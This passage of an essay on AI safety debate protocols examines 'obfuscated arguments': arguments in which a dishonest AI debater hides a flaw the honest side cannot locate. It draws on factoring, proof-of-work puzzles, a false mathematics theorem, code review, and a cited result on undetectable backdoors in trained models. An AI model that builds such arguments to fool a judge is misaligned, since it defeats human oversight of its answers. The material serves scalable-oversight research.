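The post's counterexample is the proof-of-work puzzle, in which a solver receives a random string *x* and must find a string *w* such that hashing the two together produces a prescribed output. Suppose the output has 128 bits and *w* is long enough that a solution almost certainly exists. A dishonest side can claim that no *w* works for a given *x*, then split this claim into cases by the bits of *w*.

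To plant an answer, the honest side needs an *x* and a *w* that work together. If it picks *x* first, it has to solve the puzzle. If it picks *w* first, each *x* it tries has only a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of working. If it starts from the prescribed output, it has to run the hash function backwards. Finding one pair would take about 2¹²⁸ hashes, so the honest side can't make a single test question.

If the honest side could choose the output, it could pick *x* and *w* at random and publish *x* with the hash of both. Without knowing *w*, nobody could feasibly distinguish *x* and the hash from a random pair.

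The post gives other examples of questions with this freedom. In a satisfiability problem, each clause might contain three variables, some negated, and at least one of the three terms must be true. The honest side can first choose values for all the variables, then choose the negations so that these values make every clause true. It can also hide a group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network by choosing the group and adding the missing links.

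Planting an answer in this way can leave traces. A clause with three variables has eight possible patterns of negation, and the chosen values make seven of them true. If the honest side picks among the seven at random, each variable appears in the form that its chosen value makes true 4 times out of 7, instead of half the time. In a formula with many clauses, an opponent could notice this by counting and even recover most of the chosen values. To prevent this, the honest side would have to choose its clauses more carefully.

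The post also describes a general recipe. The honest side picks any question of the right form and any candidate solution, then runs the checker on them. If the checker accepts, the honest side has a solved example of the original problem. Otherwise, it has a solved example of the opposite problem, which is to find a candidate that the checker rejects. The recipe always produces a solved example of one of the two problems, but it is useful only if the opposite problem comes up in debates nearly as often as the original.

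That requirement would be unreasonable, because debaters that can find short routes would also have to answer questions about long ones. An efficient program can decide whether a network has a route of at most a given length between two points. The opposite problem, deciding whether there is a route longer than that which visits no point twice, is NP-hard, so no efficient debater should be expected to solve it.

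### "I don't know"

A commenter on the post asked why the opponent couldn't just tell the honest side "I don't know." That answer is true when the copy can't factor the planted number, and under the rules above, the honest side then has to guess again.

The reply acknowledged the problem. The protocol would need an argument that the planted questions are about as hard as the original ones. Then an opponent that kept saying "I don't know" would be giving evidence that it couldn't answer the original question either. According to the reply, nobody knew how to state this similarity in a plausibly useful way.

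In the factoring example, a judge could draw the conclusion informally. If copies of the dishonest side can't say which interval contains a factor for any of a hundred newly made products, the judge has good reason to doubt its claims about the intervals of RSA-2048. The dishonest side might answer that RSA-2048 is different because it is prime, so no interval contains a factor. The honest side could reply that the quick test shows RSA-2048 to be composite, just like the planted numbers. But that reply relies on the proof that the test is correct, which could have settled the debate without any planted questions.

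In other subjects, the honest side might have no such proof, and similarity is harder to judge. In the debate about closing a bridge, for example, the honest side could ask about a past closure in another city, where records show what drivers did. If the copy says it doesn't know, the dishonest side can reply that the other city has different roads. A judge who knows little about traffic can't easily tell whether this is a good reason or an excuse.

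The rules can't make a debater lose whenever it says "I don't know", because a dishonest side could use the same test against an honest one. It could multiply two very large primes, ask the honest side's copy to find a factor of the product, and win when the copy truthfully said it couldn't. The test is fair only if the planted question resembles something the debater has claimed to know.

### Objecting without locating the flaw

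Later protocols let the honest side respond without naming a flaw or planting an answer. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, the honest side estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and its opponent has to say whether an estimate is too high or too low. If the honest side chooses its estimates well, an opponent that doesn't know where the flaw in its own argument is can't do much better than chance.

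In Li and colleagues' protocol, the honest side can win by objecting that its opponent's answers are too sensitive, without showing that any of them is wrong.

This objection distinguishes the two arguments about RSA-2048. Halving the honest side's roughly 2,000 squarings eleven times reaches a single step. Each split has a fractional block sensitivity of 2, because either half could contain the error, so the whole calculation has a value of about 2¹¹, or 2,048. Halving the range of possible divisors also gives 2 each time, but reaching a single number takes up to 1,024 splits. If the rules allow only eleven levels, the dishonest side must use about 2⁹³ intervals at each split. A factor in any of them would overturn its claim, so the honest side can object at the first split.

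The honest side's strategy in this protocol is also simpler than in prover-estimator debate, and it works however the opponent lies. In prover-estimator debate, the honest side's best estimates can depend in a complicated way on its opponent's strategy. Li and colleagues' guarantee also covers each question separately, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions.

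These rules also prevent an honest side from winning with an argument that is just as sensitive. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction when arguments depend on human judgement. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on a fuzzy judgement at every step and is highly sensitive to changes in single pieces of evidence.

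## How far the constructions carry over to ordinary arguments

Most disputes are about matters such as whether a proof is correct, a program works or a bridge is safe. An argument about one of these can defeat an honest debater in the way the primality tree does only if it meets four conditions:

- The dishonest side can produce it cheaply.
- Its error could be in any of a great many places, and neither side knows which are likelier.
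- Doing part of the search brings the honest side hardly any closer to the error.
- It looks like an honest argument to the judge.

If the argument took as much work to build as to refute, an honest side with similar resources could refute it. If only a few steps looked suspicious, the judge could check those. If partial work toward finding the error helped, more time would expose it. If honest arguments never looked like this one, the judge could reject every argument that did.

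The primality tree meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because a judge could learn to distrust any argument that lists ranges of possible divisors. The review of 1,000 caffeine studies, one of them bad, looks just like an honest review, but it does worse on the third condition. An honest side that checks 100 studies has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the bad one, while an honest side that tries 10²⁰ divisors of RSA-2048 has practically no chance of finding a factor.

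### A false theorem about spaces

For about two decades, mathematicians had a proof published by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky and a published argument that its conclusion was false, but they didn't agree on where the proof went wrong. The proof concerns Alexander Grothendieck's idea that a space can be described by its points, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. Mathematicians call this structure an ∞-groupoid. Its rules usually hold only loosely. For example, if three paths are joined end to end, grouping them differently gives a path that can be deformed into the original one but isn't identical to it. In a strict ∞-groupoid, such rules are exact equations. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids, in which only the inverses are loose, can describe every space up to deformation.

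Voevodsky dates the paper to 1989 in an article for the Institute for Advanced Study's 2014 newsletter. The Institute's *Publications* page for him lists a two-page announcement from 1990 and mentions a later, expanded version, which other mathematicians date to 1991.

In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, which argues that strict structures cannot describe an ordinary sphere, even if one ignores everything above dimension three. A short calculation gives the idea. Let *a* and *b* be two deformations that start and end with the path that stays at one point. They can be combined one after the other, written *a* ∘ *b*, or side by side, written *a* · *b*. The interchange law relates the two operations:

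(*a* · *b*) ∘ (*c* · *d*) = (*a* ∘ *c*) · (*b* ∘ *d*)

If 1 is the deformation that changes nothing, then

*a* ∘ *b* = (*a* · 1) ∘ (1 · *b*) = (*a* ∘ 1) · (1 ∘ *b*) = *a* · *b*

*a* ∘ *b* = (1 · *a*) ∘ (*b* · 1) = (1 ∘ *b*) · (*a* ∘ 1) = *b* · *a*

So *a* · *b* and *b* · *a* are exactly equal. On a sphere, though, swapping *a* and *b* means sliding them around each other, and they can pass on either side. It can be impossible to deform one way of passing into the other. A strict structure loses the difference between them, because an exact equation doesn't show which way *a* and *b* passed.

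The calculation uses the interchange law and the deformation 1, which suggests that one of these has to be loosened. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025) notes that loosening the interchange law is enough in dimension three. Simpson suspected that the original proof went wrong in its treatment of units such as 1, and conjectured that loosening the units would also work.

### Twenty-two years to find a sentence

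Simpson could not point to a mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof. According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, he concluded that one of the two papers must contain an error. Voevodsky later gave this as one reason the matter stayed open for so long, since nobody could tell whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. In his slides for a 2014 lecture, *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky wrote that he was sure the theorem was right until the autumn of 2013.

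This resembles the situation Barnes and Christiano describe, in which each side says that the other's argument contains an error but that it can't locate the error. Here both sides were honest, and one was wrong.

Voevodsky accepted in 2013 that the theorem was false, but this did not settle which step of the proof had failed. He told the magazine Nautilus (*In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*) that he and Kapranov had proved the claim in all the difficult cases but never checked the simple one, where it was false. In an appendix to *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), Simon Henry reconstructed the proof's strategy but still described the location of the mistake as unclear. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), he described the proof's main problem as an underestimate of the possible complexity of pasting diagrams, which show how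 to glue many higher-dimensional arrows together.

In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020), almost 22 years after Simpson's paper, Amar Hadzihasanovic identified the faulty sentence. He first proved a result in his own framework that placed the fatal mistake in the second half of the original paper. He then traced it to the proof of Lemma 3.4, which others had already suspected. According to the sentence, which begins with "Therefore", one diagram can always be turned into another by a series of steps that change how the parts are bracketed or add or remove cells that do nothing. He ended his article with a counterexample to this claim.

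The delay doesn't show that the mistake was computationally hard to locate. The proof was short enough to read in full, so a checker could have tested each inference, but few people had a reason to try. Voevodsky recalled that Simpson's paper led other researchers to stop using the theorem, but that nobody challenged its authors. According to Nautilus, he went through the details himself for years without much progress, but he was convinced that the result was right.

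Partial work also helped, unlike in the primality tree. Henry's diagnosis pointed to one ingredient of the proof, and Hadzihasanovic's theorem ruled out half of the paper. The difficulty was that a single sentence covered infinitely many diagrams. A reader could easily find the sentence but needed a new idea to see that it was false. The case therefore fully meets the fourth condition, since the argument was itself an honest one, but it only partly meets the second and fails the third.

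### Checking a proof line by line

Voevodsky found another of his mistakes much more directly. In 1992–93 he wrote a paper on motivic cohomology, a branch of algebraic geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars from 1993 and used it in their own work without noticing anything wrong. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the subject while his colleague Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky then discovered that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake and the lemma was false as stated. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and he published a corrected argument in 2006.

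The flaw had survived for years because readers had not checked every step. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. A dishonest debater could use this to satisfy the fourth condition without any mathematics, but only until someone checked the argument in detail.

Locating a flaw can also be much easier than repairing it. Soon after Spencer Bloch published a paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in its first lemma. The repair replaced one paragraph with thirty pages of difficult argument and did not become public until 1993.

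Voevodsky estimated that a mathematician's work is 5 per cent insight and 95 per cent checking. That is a heavy burden for one person, and he responded by working with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules of a formal language. But 19 hours of checking for each hour of ideas is a much smaller gap than the one between writing down the primality tree and searching it.

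Lean is a widely used proof assistant of this kind. Some of the AI-written proofs of 2026 come with a version that Lean has checked, but OpenAI has also released manuscripts that nobody has formalised. When a proof is written in Lean, the program carries out all *L* checks. Unless the checker has a bug, an error can remain only in the definitions or the final statement, for instance if a definition does not capture the intended concept. A reader has to examine those, but not the thousands of steps between them.

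Readers have to do all the checking of an unformalised manuscript themselves. Such a manuscript meets the first condition if an AI system can write proofs faster than people can read them, and it may look exactly like a correct proof. But its length is finite. If a proof has 2,000 inferences and an expert needs five minutes for each, the expert can check them all in about 167 hours, and after half that time has ruled out half of the places where an error could be. The danger for readers is the number of such manuscripts, since each needs its own expert.

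Formalising a manuscript is also a way to search for its flaws. When someone translates it into Lean, the first step that Lean rejects is an obvious place to look. That step may be true but too briefly explained, as many steps in correct proofs are, so the translator still has to find out whether the gap can be filled.

### Bugs in programs

If a test is correct, its failure proves that the program contains a bug. The test may show that the program returns 80 instead of 81, but not which line is responsible. The programmer is then in the same position as a debater who has proved that RSA-2048 is composite but hasn't found its factors.

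The search is usually much easier, though. Suppose the current version of a program fails a test that it passed 1,000 changes ago. The programmer can repeatedly halve the list of changes, as in the dispute over 1,024 doublings, and narrow it to one change with ten tests. The programming tool Git can automate this search. The programmer needs to know only whether each version passes, not what it should have calculated along the way.

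Inside a single version, the programmer can trace the calculation and look for the first value that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar search in a debate. One debater has written a large change to a program, and the other says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function's steps, and the second challenges a step that calls a library function. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

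This works because both debaters can run the program on the disputed input and compare values. Partial effort helps at every stage, so the argument fails the third condition.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives an example closer to an obfuscated argument. A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one enormous function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs but can't easily say where, and the programmer probably doesn't know either. The reviewer's confidence comes from experience with similar code, so there is no failing test to start the search from.

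The example still falls short of the primality tree in two ways. If the function is full of bugs, as Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest, trying it on many inputs should expose some of them, whereas the primality tree has one false leaf among more than 10³⁰⁷. A reviewer can also refuse code written this way and ask for small functions with separate tests, because competent programmers can usually provide them. The protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly requires the author to supply enough tests that the code is probably right even if the reviewer doubts any one of them.

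Cryptography can hide a fault from testing. For example, a program might behave correctly unless the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a certain string. Testing would not find the input that triggers the fault, but a reviewer could find the line of code that compares the hash. A neural network has no such line to read. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can give it hidden behaviour that no efficient test detects. For some simple types of model, even inspecting all the internal numbers does not help. But these flaws are planted, and an outsider has no proof that they exist, so they are not examples of obfuscated arguments.

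### Physics questions

The best evidence that all four conditions can hold together comes from physics, where Barnes and Christiano's human debaters built misleading argument trees without cryptography. Barnes and Christiano reported that the tactic also appeared in debates with no fixed structure, though how much it helped there was less clear because a dishonest debater could also use vagueness or distraction. The evidence is weakest on the third condition because nobody systematically tried the trees on new experts.

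### How well language models find a wrong step

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2023), Gladys Tyen and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, an early test of how well language models locate errors in ordinary reasoning. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects. Each solution was labelled with its first wrong step, if it had one. The models had to name that step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, with about 53 per cent correct.

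*ProcessBench* (2024), by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, uses harder material. Experts marked the earliest error, if there was one, in each of 3,400 solutions, most of them to competition math problems. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero. GPT-4o scored 61.9, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini 87.9.

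Later tests used harder texts. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asks models to judge the individual steps, or find the first error, in answers that leading models gave to recent open-ended mathematics problems. Most openly available models did worse than the proprietary ones. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Guijin Son and colleagues went beyond mathematics and collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors, and only 6.1 per cent of the errors it reported were among the 91. A published paper is much longer than a competition solution and isn't divided into numbered steps, which probably accounts for part of the difference in results.

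All these scores come from models that newer ones have replaced, so they are better evidence of how the task gets harder with the material than of what current systems can do.

BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench also test a different task from the one the honest side faces in an obfuscated debate. The models in these tests did not know whether a solution contained an error, while the honest side knows that one exists, which should make its task easier. But the errors in these tests were slips by models or human authors, and nobody designed them to be hard to find. A dishonest debater would choose its steps so that the honest side could do no better than guess where the flaw is. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model could find deliberately hidden flaws, and a low score may reflect a lack of skill that better models will overcome.

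A direct test would have one model build an argument for a false conclusion, then have an equally capable model look for the flaw after being told that the conclusion is false. If the argument had 100 steps and one flaw, researchers could compare the second model's success rate with the 1 per cent expected from guessing. They could then allow that model ten times as much computation and see whether its success rate improved.

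In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that most experiments since the original debates had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to build datasets that probe it. Barnes favoured a small number of careful experiments with well-trained judges. She wanted researchers to ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing a significant margin requires many examples, which then have to be cheap and shallow.

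### The dispute over stability

The case for optimism about ordinary arguments depends on stability, the property that small errors in an argument's subclaims can't overturn its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hold that arguments based on fuzzy human judgement should be stable. If every judgement is imprecise, a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many judgements deserves suspicion, even if it is true. They expect stability in fields where people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law.

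They also point out that an honest debater needs only one stable argument. Even if it also has many unstable ones, these lose on average under the protocol's rules, so training should teach the debater to choose the stable one. If it has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer, because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are for methods that split questions into parts. She called the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

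Her main objection, made to the 2025 version of the paper, is that stability excludes conjunctive arguments, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The corrected definition of 2026 no longer excludes these arguments outright, but it doesn't help with them, because the number of debates that training needs for such arguments grows as fast as the number of leaves.

Barnes also said that the protocol does not solve the examples in the report that first described obfuscated arguments, where the honest side's own arguments were long and conjunctive. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rejects the honest ones. The protocol rejects such arguments in a principled way, with a proof that the honest estimator needs only moderately more computation than its opponent. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, suggested that this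 proof might be significant news for people who had worried about false answers being accepted. Barnes replied that she had always seen the difficulty as getting true answers accepted.

The two sides therefore largely agree about what the protocol does, but disagree about how often an honest debater will have only a long conjunctive argument. Mathematical proofs are the clearest examples of such arguments, but a proof assistant can check them without a debate. The dispute is about long conjunctive arguments whose steps no program can check, such as the physics arguments and the argument about the bridge.

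### Finding independent evidence

Barnes accepted that her experiments may have made matters look worse than they are. The honest debaters might have won more often if they had used several independent lines of evidence. In a physics debate, for example, a debater could solve the problem once using energy and once using forces.

How much a second derivation helps depends on whether both could be wrong together. Suppose each is a conjunctive argument with 1,000 steps, and the conclusion stands if either is sound. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time. In the worst case, however, an error in one always comes with an error in the other. The steps can be matched into 1,000 pairs, each with one step from each derivation, and the conclusion is overturned if both steps in any pair are false. The two derivations together therefore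 have a fractional block sensitivity of 1,000, the same as one alone.

Brown-Cohen and Irving list the extension to ordinary arguments as an open problem. They ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately tell whether they are independent, and how often independent evidence exists. They also ask whether stable arguments exist under weaker assumptions.

Pfau proposed testing the question on a kind of judgement that mathematicians make all the time. Debaters who have read a textbook argue, before a judge who has not, about whether the book uses one given theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so checking proofs would not settle the matter. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau thought it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

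An artificial construction can produce as much evidence as anyone wants. Suppose the answers to many subclaims determine a polynomial of degree at most 10. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than 10 points. If an error in the answers changes the polynomial, it therefore changes at least 990 of the values at 1,000 points chosen in advance, and a checker who can calculate the right value at one random point among them catches the error at least 99 per cent of the time. The construction turns one wrong answer into hundreds of wrong values, which is the opposite of what an obfuscated argument does.

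Irving mentioned a method of this type to explain why stability is not enough and the honest debater must also know the answers to the subclaims it offers. Each value of the polynomial can depend on all the original answers, so a debater that doesn't know them may be unable to calculate even one value. The third requirement is compactness, meaning that the argument must be small enough to debate. Barnes said that compactness and stability trade off, and that what ultimately matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest.

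Some knowledge may have no argument that meets all three requirements. Barnes's example, which she credits to Christiano, is a model that learns to translate between two languages without seeing a translation. It might translate a sentence correctly using patterns in an enormous amount of text, even though no short argument could show a judge that the translation is right. She added that such cases may be relatively rare.

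### When obfuscation is possible

Another hope is that dishonest debaters will rarely manage to build obfuscated arguments. Barnes thinks it plausible that the recipe she and Christiano gave for building them on ordinary subjects fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The recipe requires subclaims that neither debater can settle. In the bridge example, debaters who know a great deal about traffic may be able to settle most of the subclaims that bear on the answer.

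A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* goes further and suggests that obfuscation may be possible only in circumstances that people could learn to identify. An obfuscated argument has to spread the probability of error over many leaves. This is easy with a number's possible divisors, but the commenter thought it might be hard in many subjects, and that people might be able to know this. Even for translation without examples, the commenter expected a lie to lead to a contradiction fairly soon, because someone who mistranslates a word has to account for every other sentence in which it occurs.

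The same comment proposes trying to build an obfuscated argument against the primality test to see what gets in the way. With Fermat's test, one obstacle is that the honest side can calculate every intermediate step. If the dishonest side falsely claims that 2^8050 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8051, it has to give false values for some of those steps, and the honest side can trace the error to a single squaring or doubling. The dishonest side would need subclaims that the honest side can't settle by calculation, and this calculation doesn't contain any.

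The reply contrasts factoring with weaker cases, such as searching for the best plan, where an opponent with more resources can usually expose a poor answer. Factoring has a very wide gap between having nothing and having a factor, and a reasonable increase in resources doesn't close it. To rule out obfuscation this strong in ordinary arguments, someone would have to show that gaps this wide occur only alongside extra structure that the honest side can exploit.

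In factoring, it is easy to create a question with a known answer, and the honest side can use this. The proof-of-work puzzle has an equally wide gap between the difficulty of finding an answer and of checking one, but nobody knows how to create a puzzle with a known answer, so a general result would need some other feature that such problems share. For arguments about physics or traffic, nobody has yet measured whether this gap exists.
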